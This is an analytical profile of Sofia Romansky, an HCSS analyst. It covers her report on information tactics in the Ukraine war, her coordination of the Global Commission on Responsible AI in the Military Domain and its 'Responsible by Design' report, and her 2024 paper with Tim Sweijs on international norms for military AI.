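# Sofia Romansky: career and work on the governance of military AI

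## Education, career at HCSS and research interests

Sofia Romansky is a strategic analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, where she works on the governance of military artificial intelligence. She coordinated the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government started. Her two main papers on the subject, from 2024 and 2025, are about norms and trust-building steps that states might agree on. Her background is in the study of wartime information rather than engineering or weapons law.

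HCSS is an independent institute that studies geopolitics, defence and security and advises governments on them. HCSS (2026) reported that Marijke Wolfs, who becomes its director in January 2027, wants to turn its insights into options for government and business. Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and image analysis to decision support and weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are a small part of it. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits that began in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission at the first summit, according to *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, one of the Commission's policy notes (Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, 2025).

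Most available information about Romansky's career comes from her employer or from speaker biographies. These sources are reliable enough for degrees and dates, but much less reliable for how important a piece of work was.

### Studies and entry into HCSS

Romansky studied at the University of Amsterdam for a bachelor's degree in Politics, Psychology, Law and Economics, a single programme in which she specialised in politics and minored in communication science. She took her master's in International Relations and Diplomacy at Leiden University, which runs the programme with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch institute for international affairs. She completed both degrees cum laude, according to her HCSS staff biography. She wrote her master's thesis on digital humour in Ukrainian responses to Russia's invasion.

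Romansky told HCSS in an interview that she applied to the master's in large part because it sets aside a full semester for an internship. She had assumed that graduates in her field had to choose between policy making and academia. Through Clingendael, which works with HCSS on many projects, she discovered think tanks, which seemed to her to combine the two.

Her internship began on 1 February 2022, during the second semester of her first year at Leiden and three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She could translate Ukrainian and Russian sources directly, which quickly gave her a role that interns don't usually have. Her more ordinary work included reviewing literature, checking other people's papers, working on arms control and missile defence, and designing "serious games" that teach through simulation. In a blog post for HCSS, she also described researching whether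 European sanctions were hurting Russia's military industry, work that led to an opinion piece in the Dutch newspaper *NRC*.

She extended the internship to December 2022 so that she could present her report on the war. HCSS suggested a job at about that time, but she still had a thesis to write, so they agreed that she would start the following September. HCSS (2023) announced her arrival as a junior strategic analyst on 6 September 2023. By April 2025 the institute was calling her a strategic analyst. The latest dated source for her post, HCSS's *Sofia Romansky* (2026), is a notice of 16 November 2026 that gives the same title.

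### The report on information in the Ukraine war

HCSS lets every intern write a "snapshot", a short paper produced with an analyst. Romansky's became a full report, *The parallel front* (2022), which she wrote with Lotje Boswinkel and Michel Rademaker. It was part of a project on influencing human behaviour commissioned by the Royal Netherlands Army. Romansky said that she was the lead author and took charge of every step. The scheme for classifying tactics comes from an earlier HCSS report, of April 2022, which Boswinkel and Rademaker wrote with two others, so Romansky's own contribution is more likely to be in the case studies than in the theory.

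In the report, Romansky and colleagues ask how the Ukrainian and Russian armed forces used information in the first seven months of the war to change what people did on the ground. They study messages that influence the people who receive them, rather than jamming and cyberattacks, which disable an enemy's equipment. They divide the battlefield into three levels: physical (people and units), informational (channels and messages) and cognitive (how people make sense of what they hear). A tactic can exploit reality by attaching an emotion or an authority to something that already exists. It can manipulate reality, for instance by repeating a fact or changing the order in which events are revealed. It can also distort reality through false information or a story that frames events in a new way.

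The authors used posts by defence ministries and soldiers, news reports and expert analyses as evidence, and they checked news items against other international sources. Despite Romansky's language skills, the footnotes overwhelmingly cite English-language material. Two of the cited articles are in Ukrainian and none is in Russian, so what Russian officials said comes mostly through outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. These sources are adequate for following each side's public claims but a weak basis for knowing how Russian soldiers received them.

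Two of the seven cases concern morale. On the first day of the invasion, the Russian warship *Moskva* ordered the border guards on Snake Island, in the Black Sea, to surrender, and they answered with an obscenity. President Zelenskyy announced that all had died and named them Heroes of Ukraine. Two days later the border service said they were probably alive, and in March they came home in a prisoner exchange. By then the insult had become a rallying cry, and it later inspired a postage stamp that raised money for the army. The other case is the Ghost of Kyiv, a fighter pilot. Ukrainian government accounts credited the pilot with six kills in thirty hours, and some sources later claimed as many as 49. At the end of April the Ukrainian air force admitted that the pilot was a myth, but people kept sharing the story, often with the caption "I want to believe". Romansky and colleagues conclude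 that a story's effect on morale doesn't depend much on its truth, but they also note that critics began to treat Ukraine as willing to lie throughout the war, and that its campaign moved towards the deeds of ordinary people.

Three cases concern military movement:

- **The sinking of the *Moskva*, April 2022.** Ukraine said that two of its missiles had hit the ship. Russia blamed a fire and then a storm. Other Russian ships moved further from the Ukrainian coast.
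- **The explosions in Crimea, August 2022.** At least eight Russian aircraft were lost at the Saky airbase. Russia first blamed careless workers, and for days Ukraine claimed nothing officially, which left Russia guessing about what weapon could reach so far behind the front.
- **The Antonovskyi bridge at Kherson, July and August 2022.** After each strike Ukraine declared the bridge unusable, and Russia insisted that it could repair it. Russia meanwhile built pontoon bridges and started a ferry.

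In the last two cases, Ukrainians drew attention to places. Soldiers trapped in the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol posted videos of the children and the wounded inside. Foreign pressure grew, and the United Nations and the Red Cross helped get the civilians out by 7 May. Ukrainians also celebrated "hero settlements" such as Chornobaivka, a village where Russian forces repeatedly lost equipment. The authors think this publicity raised the stakes of each battle there and made it harder for Russian forces to move covertly.

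Much of this analysis struggles to establish cause and effect. Romansky and colleagues say at the outset that they will map tactics without judging how well they worked, but then they do judge. They attribute the Russian fleet's retreat to the likely pressure of the Ukrainian narrative, since a fleet that believed the fire was accidental would have had no need to move. But the Russian navy presumably knew that a missile had hit its flagship, and the threat of more missiles was reason enough to retreat. The bridge example has the same problem, because Russia needed pontoons once the road deck had holes in it. Crimea is a better example because Russia lacked the information itself (which weapon was used and from where), but they predict Russian caution there without documenting it. Azovstal is perhaps the most convincing of the seven examples, since few people abroad had heard of the steelworks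 before the videos.

The authors are more careful about intention. A phrase that looks like part of a planned campaign may have started with one soldier and spread because others liked it, and they doubt that an outsider can always tell the difference. They therefore want governments to consider that even true statements may not have the intended effect, armies to train soldiers to handle the online world, and researchers to build an archive of the war's competing narratives while the war is still going on.

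### From disinformation to AI

When Romansky joined the staff in September 2023, HCSS listed her interests as Russia's invasion, deterrence, and narratives and disinformation online. In a later biography, from when she was still a junior analyst, HCSS added the impact of AI on the social and military domains, listing it first, and removed deterrence.

Two projects account for the change. One examined how generative AI from 2018 onward (systems that produce text, images or sound) affects social stability. This was close to her earlier subject, since the Ghost of Kyiv story had circulated with footage made in a video game. The other project, on the hardware and software that allow AI to run autonomous systems, was less closely related. In both, she concentrated on computer vision, which lets a machine interpret images, and on generative models that handle several kinds of media at once. She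 later added work on international norms and confidence-building measures, which HCSS now lists alongside the two earlier projects.

She still works on disinformation, which HCSS now groups under "hybrid threats", hostile acts that stay below open war or accompany it. Outside HCSS, she has researched the green transition in the military for the Young Thinkers programme of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Through that work, she took part in a panel at the 2023 NATO Youth Summit.

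### Talks, teaching and recent writing

Romansky returned to the NATO Youth Summit in April 2025, in Budva, Montenegro, for a panel on hybrid threats in the digital age. She said there that Ukraine had become a testing ground for new military capabilities. Her main point was that one should ask both how AI changes an adversary's tactics and how it "risks creating new vulnerabilities within societies" (HCSS, 2025). The second question is more useful, because if a weakness comes from how a society itself uses AI, catching foreign fakes will not remove it. That year she also spoke at an academic conference of NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for the alliance's future development.

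She gave her fullest public introduction to military AI in a talk hosted by the student think tank GA! at Utrecht University on 9 February 2026. According to HCSS, she named four reasons why AI had become central to defence policy: advances in neural networks, especially large language models; steady improvement in chips; growing competition between great powers; and proof on the battlefield that the technology matters. She said AI appeals to armed forces because it can speed up the whole cycle of an operation, from observation and orientation to decision and action. States compete over AI and also use it to signal strength.

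She described both technical and human obstacles. An army has to master a complicated system and needs institutional safeguards to ensure that people use it well. These safeguards conflict with the speed that makes AI attractive, because a faster cycle leaves officers less time to question the system's recommendations. Romansky raised preserving human agency and responsibility as a separate challenge. She ended with global governance, which she considers worth pursuing despite its pitfalls because states can learn from one another and the problems cross borders.

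She also spoke on science and technology at the 2026 Conference on World Affairs. According to her biography for that event, the University of Colorado's *Sofia Romansky*, she is a guest expert in NATO's Defence Education Enhancement Programme, which supports military education in partner countries. In that role, she is helping to develop a reference curriculum, or model syllabus, on AI as a tool of military power.

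Both that biography and the one at HCSS mention a personal interest in "epistemic responsibility" in discussions of AI. Philosophers use the term for the duty to form one's beliefs with care. Neither biography specifies which part of that literature Romansky has in mind, or whether she means the duties of users, developers or commanders. Her author profile at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Sofia Romansky*, describes responsibility as a central concept in her research on AI generally.

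Romansky wrote her most recent essay, *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, with Jason Warner. The American magazine *Defense One* published it on 16 October 2026 (Warner and Romansky, 2026). HCSS reprinted it a month later as an essay by Romansky, without naming Warner in its introduction. Warner and Romansky argue that the most urgent risk in military AI is mundane: the people who shape it have neither a common vocabulary nor common data. A general, an engineer, a lawyer and a human rights advocate each mean something different by "autonomy". HCSS adds in its summary that defence leaders should pay for shared tools such as the AI-Military Integration Database.

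In May 2026 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened its annual webinar series on military AI with a session on the same problem. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises the session. Two officials could use different labels for the same weapon and both be right. For example, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy require it.

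But Just Security also points out that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract, which gives them a reason to be vague. Warner and Romansky acknowledge that the people in these discussions have different incentives, with some eager to adopt military AI and others trying to regulate it. An agreed glossary would make it easier to see when a state or a company is stretching a term, but it would not make them want to stop. Calling the lack of a glossary the most urgent risk in the field seems too strong.

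## Coordinating the Global Commission on military AI

### Origin, members and end

The Global Commission was launched at the 2023 REAIM summit. HCSS acted as its secretariat at the foreign ministry's request. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, became chair in early 2024, and the members first met in Washington that July, more than a year after the launch. According to HCSS, the Commission was meant to help the many communities that work on military AI understand one another and, by linking their discussions, to help states develop norms, or shared expectations of how to behave. Its initial term was two years.

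In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Romansky counted 18 commissioners and around 40 experts, most of them academics. The final list, in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), also has 18 commissioners, including Yun, but 31 experts. The commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. The commissioners deliberated and are responsible for the conclusions, while the experts advised them and wrote policy notes.

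The experts produced 19 of these notes with support from the British foreign ministry, according to the *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which GC REAIM sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. Their topics include generative AI in weapons, how commanders weigh civilian harm when software advises them, and the minerals and personal data that Africa supplies for military AI. Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf sorted military uses of AI into 75 contexts, each with its own requirements.

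The Commission met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. Its last meeting was in The Hague, during the NATO summit of June 2025. The Commission published its main report on 24 September 2025 and then closed.

### What Romansky did

Romansky was the project coordinator in a secretariat of three HCSS staff members. Michel Rademaker, her co-author on the Ukraine report, headed it, and Tim Sweijs was the scientific adviser. GC REAIM also credits her as "penholder" and creator of the report's visuals. In diplomacy, a penholder usually keeps the working text of a document and enters the changes that others agree on. The credit shows that she handled the text, but it doesn't identify which passages she wrote.

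The chair and commissioners took sole responsibility for the report, so it is not a statement of Romansky's views. Van den Hoven, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Denise Garcia, and the lawyers Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez and Thompson Chengeta formed the drafting committee, and three of the experts reviewed the text as it developed. Chengeta wrote the first draft of the submission to the UN, and GC REAIM thanks the secretariat, among others, for edits, wording and ideas. The main report cites Romansky's research only in its footnotes, which refer to her 2025 paper and an earlier one she wrote with Sweijs.

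She became one of the report's main presenters after it came out. On 16 October 2025 she briefed diplomats on its structure and content at a side-event of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Horowitz and one of the experts, Giacomo Persi Paoli, then gave their reflections, as UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025) records. (UNODA is the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.)

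Later that month she discussed the report on the podcast *Responsible Bytes* with its host, Zena Assaad, one of the three experts who had reviewed the text. In the notes for the episode, *Responsible by design*, Assaad lists the difficulty of reaching consensus among such different people as one of the topics.

### The report "Responsible by Design"

The Commission's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that law and ethics should shape a military AI system from the start. By the time an officer uses the system, it may be too late to fix bad training data, a missed test or a vague statement of purpose. The commissioners apply this idea to the organisation around the system as well as to the software, since an army also decides who gets trained, who can object and who answers for mistakes.

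Military AI is a very broad category, so the Commission had to decide where governance matters most. It rated twelve kinds of military activity on four criteria:

- how far the military use differs from civilian uses
- how much harm a failure could do
- how heavily the system relies on machine learning
- how easily a fault could spread to other systems

Four areas ranked highest: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and cyber and information operations. Military medicine rated high for potential harm but got a lower priority because it overlaps so much with civilian practice. The ratings came from the members' discussions, so they are expert judgements rather than measurements.

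GC REAIM makes five core recommendations:

1. Anchor military AI in international law and ethical principles, in enough detail to mark out unlawful uses.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
4. Set up a permanent dialogue between states, armed forces, industry and civil society, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting.
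5. Create a network of experts to share knowledge and help states build their capacity.

The nuclear recommendation is the most concrete of the five, but it is weaker than it looks. The commissioners note that France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made commitments of this kind, so a binding agreement would be the new part. But in the explanation under the recommendation, they write that states could pursue it through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and the next government can usually drop a policy declaration.

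The recommendation is also narrow, covering only the decision to authorise use. It leaves room for AI that detects an incoming attack or drafts the options, and a leader with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on both. In its submission to the UN, GC REAIM reported that some members saw any integration of AI into nuclear command and control as a red line.

Beyond the core five, the commissioners want states to negotiate a binding agreement on preventing incidents with military AI. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They think it worked because it dealt with one specific danger, an accidental clash that escalates into an unwanted war. That makes it a good precedent for drones or ships that meet in the open, but a less obvious one for software inside a headquarters,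 which the other side can't see.

### One system from design to use

The Commission's running example is the decision-support system, a program that analyses data, predicts what may happen or recommends what to do. The Singapore Armed Forces, for instance, are testing and gradually introducing one that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options.

Before development starts, planners define the system's purpose and limits. Legal and ethical experts identify the laws that apply and plan how to comply with them at each later stage. The developers then work with the officers who will use the system. They check the training data for errors and bias, and keep a record of datasets, settings and important design decisions. They can also build in "defeaters", signals that give an operator grounds to question or override a recommendation.

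Next, the army tests the system as rigorously as it would any other safety-critical equipment and reviews whether its use would be lawful. It also trains the people. The commissioners worry about several habits of mind here:

- **Automation bias.** Users accept a recommendation uncritically, even when other evidence contradicts it.
- **Anchoring.** An early machine estimate, such as a projected number of casualties, skews a commander's later judgement after better data have come in.
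- **Deskilling.** A commander who always has the machine's assessment gradually loses the ability to make one unaided.

Once the system is in service, written procedures set out what officers may and may not use it for. The commander still judges proportionality, or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The system alerts its operators if an unexpected situation could threaten protected people, and logs show where humans stepped in. After an operation, the army reviews how the system performed and reports malfunctions. It retests the system after significant updates. When it retires the system, it wipes the data and disposes of the hardware.

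Most of this is sensible and familiar, and the commissioners often point out that armed forces already do much of it for other equipment. The difficulty comes during use. The report recommends that operators be able to contest an AI system's recommendation "when operationally viable", and in a fast-moving fight it often won't be. The commissioners acknowledge that speed could turn people into "mere rubber stampers". They rely on duties at every earlier stage and a traceable chain of responsibility, which should prevent some errors and make it easier to establish fault but don't give operators more time.

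GC REAIM's submission to the UN listed more accurate targeting as a possible way to reduce harm to civilians. But its final report finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets in armed conflict has this effect, and reports repeated failures, including the misclassification of civilians.

The guidance for companies is mostly voluntary. The commissioners recommend that companies track whether armed forces are repurposing their civilian products, involve users early and let employees raise ethical concerns. They add that governments can apply more pressure by writing such requirements into their purchasing contracts, so that any company that wants a contract has to show how it reduced the risks.

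### Her criticism of the Commission

Romansky published an unusually frank assessment of the Commission in May 2025, while she was still coordinating it. She wrote that it had a mandate to bring different groups together but "does not involve industry or experts from key state actors". She added that it had stayed mostly separate from the REAIM process in 2024, which limited its immediate effect on the negotiations.

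Romansky compared the Commission with the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs with Microsoft. By her account, both bodies date from 2024. RAISE had 21 members from government, industry and academia, and she described its membership as global, whereas the Commission's leaned towards Europe and North America. RAISE had published a policy brief by September 2024 and held a conference in March 2025, before the Commission had produced its main outputs. She thought both could become important sources of expertise, but that their expert groups needed more structure and direction.

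The evidence supports her point about industry. The commissioners seem to be mainly academics, along with some current and former officials, and none is known chiefly for work at a large AI developer or arms manufacturer. The Commission invited outside comments on its drafts in early 2025 and again that summer. Respondents included the International Committee of the Red Cross, several research and advocacy groups, the NATO Innovation Fund and ministries from six countries, but no company that builds AI. The Commission thus wrote a chapter of guidance for industry with little industry involvement, and the chapter recommends RAISE as an example of how to involve companies.

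The point about key states is harder to judge because "experts from key state actors" is ambiguous. If she meant people who live and work in the leading military powers, her claim conflicts with the membership list, which includes Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, Russell, who teaches in California, and Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If she meant people who could speak for those governments, she was largely right. Ministries from six countries commented (Kenya, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, South Korea and Singapore), but none from the United States, China or Russia did.

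The Commission itself described its relationship to the summits differently. In its submission, GC REAIM said that it had "worked closely" with the Seoul summit of September 2024 and contributed to the outcome document. In its final report, it said only that members took part in the summit and exchanged knowledge that informed the report. The timing supports Romansky's version, because the Commission had first met only two months before Seoul. Individual members may well have helped with the text, but the Commission as a body had little to offer yet.

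Her comparison contains some tension, because she faults the Commission for standing apart from a diplomatic process but praises RAISE because its independence from politics lets people speak openly. Both judgements can be right, since a government created the Commission alongside a series of summits and RAISE had no such role. But if distance from governments helps RAISE, the Commission's distance in 2024 can't have been purely a weakness. Having Microsoft as a partner also has a drawback, because the company has a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's own survey of military AI includes work that Microsoft does for the Australian Army.

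Most of the arguments for the Commission's value came from people close to it. At the side-event in October 2025, Horowitz argued that the report connects civilian discussions of AI safety with military discussions of how to use AI, and that all states should be able to support its practical advice. Persi Paoli said that it gives states many ways to reduce risks domestically. This is a good reply to the complaint about absent powers, because a defence ministry can improve its testing without waiting for the United States or China. But both men were members of the Commission. Persi Paoli also heads the UNIDIR programme on security and technology, so the two bodies that Romansky compared had some people in common.

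Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave a more independent assessment. She said that the Commission's mix of regions and disciplines could be a model for connecting research with policy, and she praised the report for explaining the technology in terms that diplomats can follow. She also welcomed its red lines, which according to UNODA include a prohibition on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously and a bar on AI in nuclear decision-making. The five core recommendations are narrower. They contain no general ban on autonomous targeting, and on nuclear weapons they cover only the decision to authorise use. Nakamitsu said that the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires".

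### The summits and the UN votes

Since 2023, states have dealt with military AI at the REAIM summits, which produce political statements that governments can endorse, and in the UN General Assembly, which votes on resolutions. Neither the statements nor the resolutions are legally binding.

| Text | Date | Support | Notable absences or opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | 58 states | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
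| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 63 states | China |
| UN resolution on military AI, vote in the First Committee | Autumn 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstentions | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| The same resolution, vote in the full General Assembly | 24 December 2024 | 159 for | |
| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States and China |

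The figures for the first two summits come from GC REAIM. Romansky gives slightly different numbers, 57 and 64. She also names the six states that abstained in the First Committee: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

The summit texts have lost the support of the United States and China, the states whose support matters most. Both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 one, and neither endorsed the 2026 one. The UN resolution received much more support, but it also called for less. Its main practical result was a consultation, which governments could vote for without changing anything in their armed forces. The Secretary-General collected the views of states and civil society, including a submission from the Commission.

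The Call to Action, the Blueprint and the 2024 resolution all came before the Commission's report, so it could not have influenced them. The obvious opportunity for states to use the report was the A Coruña summit, which the Commission had expected in September 2025, the month the report came out. The Commission wanted states to turn the Blueprint into a "Plan for Action" there, but the summit met in February 2026, more than four months after the Commission closed. HCSS reported on the Commission's presence at the summit, but that does not show that states adopted any of its recommendations.

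The Commission also had a chance to influence the UN. By the side-event of October 2025, only three weeks after the report was published, the Netherlands had tabled a follow-on draft resolution on military AI, and its ambassador invited feedback on the report there. UNODA does not attribute any part of the draft to the Commission. Similar wording would be weak evidence of influence, because the commissioners had set out to turn the earlier summit declarations into practical guidance, and a later text could have taken the same idea from either the declarations or the report.

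The Commission's recommendation that a permanent dialogue grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting already looks optimistic, since 19 months separated the first summit from the second and another 17 passed before the third. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI by consensus in August 2025, but limited both to civilian uses. The commissioners would like a similar panel for military AI.

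## Her case for more specific international norms

Governments have signed many statements about military AI, but Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, found that most of these cover only general concepts. They want states to agree on technical and operational details, and to cover a system's whole life, from production to use in battle. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper with HCSS in September 2024, a year after Romansky joined HCSS's staff. She wrote it with Tim Sweijs, HCSS's director of research. The paper doesn't specify who wrote which part, so the argument belongs to both of them.

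### How norms spread

A norm is a shared expectation that isn't legally binding, although states can later turn it into law. Sweijs and Romansky take their account of how norms spread from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. A norm emerges when a "norm entrepreneur", such as a government or a campaign, proposes a rule and persuades others to see the problem the same way. It cascades once enough important states have accepted it, because the rest then have more reason to follow. Finally, states internalize the norm, and it becomes part of their values, interests and ordinary behaviour. The process doesn't always run in that order, and norms on military AI are still near the start.

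States can also pretend to follow a norm. Some endorse it to improve their reputation or join the discussion, but change nothing. Others interpret the wording so broadly that it permits what they were already doing. Governments that object can condemn these states but often have few ways to punish them.

Sweijs and Romansky therefore judge a norm by three tests:

- Adoptability: whether the states that matter would agree to it, given their interests and values.
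- Verifiability: whether anyone can establish that a state is complying, by inspecting the technology or by monitoring how the state uses it.
- Enforceability: whether anyone can make a state comply. The means range from export controls and limits hard-coded into a system to public condemnation and legal responsibility after the fact.

These tests conflict. A vague norm is easy to adopt because a state can sign it and carry on as before, but for the same reason it is hard to verify or enforce.

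### Six obstacles to agreement

AI is a general-purpose technology with no agreed definition. A rule that makes sense for image analysis may be useless for a weapon. States can therefore spend years debating what a norm covers before they discuss what it requires. Sweijs and Romansky suggest choosing a definition that fits the purpose of each agreement instead of seeking a perfect one.

The inputs are also hard to control. People can copy software and data easily, and some computer-vision models are free to download. Chips are easier to track, but civilian industry uses many of the same ones, their supply chain crosses many countries, and older processors can often run a trained model. For these reasons, some experts doubt that the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are a good template.

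Private companies design most of the software for military AI, a few firms dominate chip production, and armed forces adapt and use the result. Each has its own interests, and a norm that governments agree on doesn't directly bind the companies.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a weapon used AI. An AI-enabled system can look the same as an ordinary one, switch between modes, or receive new software after an inspection. One example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, which is a drone that hovers over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it and explodes. A UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. But according to *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025), a policy note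 for the Global Commission, the manufacturer had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

Competition between states makes this worse. Nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring, so governments are reluctant to give any of it up. They also worry that materials and components they trade with a rival will end up in its weapons. Negotiators then tend to settle for minimal terms that everyone can accept.

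AI develops faster than governments can make policy, which Sweijs and Romansky call the "AI power paradox", a term they take from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman. This creates pressure to act quickly, though some actors are happy with the delay. Early rules shape later ones, so a hasty rule could do lasting damage, but a careful one may be out of date by the time it is adopted.

The authors don't rank these obstacles, but verification and rivalry seem the most serious. Better drafting can deal with definitions, but a government that can't check what its rivals are doing has a reason to refuse even a well-written norm.

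### Counting words in thirteen documents

Sweijs and Romansky compared 13 international documents. Seven are about military AI, including the call to action from the first REAIM summit, a US political declaration, a summary of NATO's AI strategy, and the guiding principles that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in 2019. The other six, such as the EU AI Act, are about AI more broadly. (Sweijs and Romansky mention seven of these in the text but list six.) They included the broader documents because most AI is dual-use, so civilian rules influence what people expect of armed forces.

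They looked for a numbered or lettered list of principles in each document, or searched the text if there was none. They sorted the principles into seven focus areas and checked these against the academic literature. Other researchers might have ended up with a different number. Alisha Anand and Harry Deng identified 18 principles for UNIDIR, using a similar method on a wider set of documents.

The authors then scored the attention each document gives each area as low, medium or high, based on the area's share of the words and the amount of detail. International law takes up one of ten points in the American declaration, which they scored as low, and four of eleven in the UN expert group's principles, which they scored as high.

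The method is, as they say, "admittedly rough". A word count can show what the drafters chose to develop, and it is good at finding principles that everyone names without explaining, which is the kind of gap they were looking for. It can't show whether states obey a principle or how much it constrains them, since a short prohibition can restrict an army more than a long statement of intentions. The evidence about other kinds of military AI is also thin, because four of the seven military documents deal only with autonomous weapons.

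A larger problem is that some norms are never written down. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* criticises the standard models of norm emergence for favouring public deliberation over practice. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who advised the Commission, makes the same point about human control over the use of force. Several of the main international texts endorse some version of human control, but none specifies how much is enough. Bode's policy note looks for the answer in how armed forces have designed and used weapons since the 1960s.

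Eighty-nine states operate air defence systems, and a human supervises most of these systems, at least on paper. But the system does most of the detecting and tracking, and the operator often has only a few seconds to approve an attack. Bode found similar problems with loitering munitions and decision-support software, and she concludes that states have gradually come to accept reduced human control as appropriate. If she is right, a word count would show growing support for human control while armies were accepting less of it. Her inference also has a weakness, because an army may use a system without thinking that its level of control is right. Sweijs and Romansky say that norms grow out of repeated dealings between states, but they analysed only texts.

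### How the seven areas score

The ratings on the three tests are separate from the attention scores. They are the authors' own judgements, informed by the documents and the literature. The ratings appear in both the text and a summary table in the annex, and the two don't always match. Each cell below lists adoptability, verifiability and enforceability, in that order.

| Focus area | Ratings in the text | Ratings in the annex |
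| --- | --- | --- |
| Accordance with international law | High; low; low | High; low to medium; low |
| Responsibility and accountability | Relatively high; difficult; difficult | High; medium; medium |
| Explainability and traceability | Medium; feasible; complicated | Medium; low now, potentially high; low now, potentially high |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Comparatively high; potentially high; potentially somewhat lower | High; high if prevention has failed; high |
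| Reliability | Comparatively high; no clear rating; no clear rating | High; medium; medium |
| Governability | Relatively low; comparatively higher; low | Low; medium; low |
| Exchange of practices | No clear ratings | Low; medium; low |

The international law norm scores high on adoptability because it requires so little. States agree that military AI is not exempt from the law, but the documents rarely name the treaties or principles that apply. Without practical criteria or agreed red lines, there is nothing to verify and no clear point at which to impose a penalty.

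Explainability means that people can understand why a system reached a result, and traceability means that they can follow an output back to its inputs. Sweijs and Romansky are fairly optimistic about both, because an inspector can check whether a developer built in such features, and industry standards could require them. But less transparent models sometimes perform better, and armies have reasons to keep their systems secret. An explanation also helps only people who can interpret it. Sweijs and Romansky cite a study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in which people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to over-trust it. This over-trust levelled off among the best informed.

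An outsider can most easily verify a failure after it has happened, so the high ratings for bias and harm are little evidence that anyone could check whether an army had taken precautions. Yet the authors criticise existing initiatives for responding to harm instead of preventing it.

The low adoptability score for governability is the least convincing result. The paper defines governability as people's ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. Armies have good reasons to want that, and both NATO and the United States feature it prominently in their principles. The reasons given for the low score are mostly about other issues, such as whose guidelines apply when one country lends a system to another. The annex describes governability as a "meta-agreement" that justifies having governance initiatives at all. The paper seems to use the word both for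 control over a machine and for governance between states, and the low score fits the second meaning much better.

They expect little from a global exchange of practices, because states already share military AI within blocs, such as the AUKUS pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They find reliability more promising, since every army wants weapons that work, but it is hard to decide what to test. For example, the individual drones in a swarm may behave unpredictably while the swarm as a whole performs better.

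### From principles to specific duties

Sweijs and Romansky make a recommendation for each area. They say states should specify which legal principles apply to which military uses, bring technical details into political talks, and write standards for testing reliability and for preventing bias before it does harm. States should also decide who may intervene to stop a system, and they should share information with companies and researchers.

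They discuss responsibility in the most detail. Almost all the documents say that humans remain responsible, but the military ones do not specify where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins. They draw on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who identified four responsibility gaps that AI can create. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, people may be unable to explain their own actions, citizens may get no explanation from public agencies, and those who design or use a system may not know or care about their duties.

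*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters: a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Suppose an army then attacks civilians because of such an error. The developer knew what the training data contained, the defence ministry bought the system without testing it in a desert, the commander sent it to the desert anyway, and the operator approved the target. All four can agree that "humans are responsible" and still blame one another.

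A norm covering the system's whole life would give each party a separate duty. The developer would have to disclose the training conditions, the ministry to test the system in the terrain where it will operate, and the commander to keep within the tested limits. The operator would need enough time and information to refuse. Sweijs and Romansky use Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis's idea of "responsible reliance", under which each person must be able to rely on the others having done their part to keep the system lawful. If the blame falls only on the last person in the chain, everyone else has less reason to be careful.

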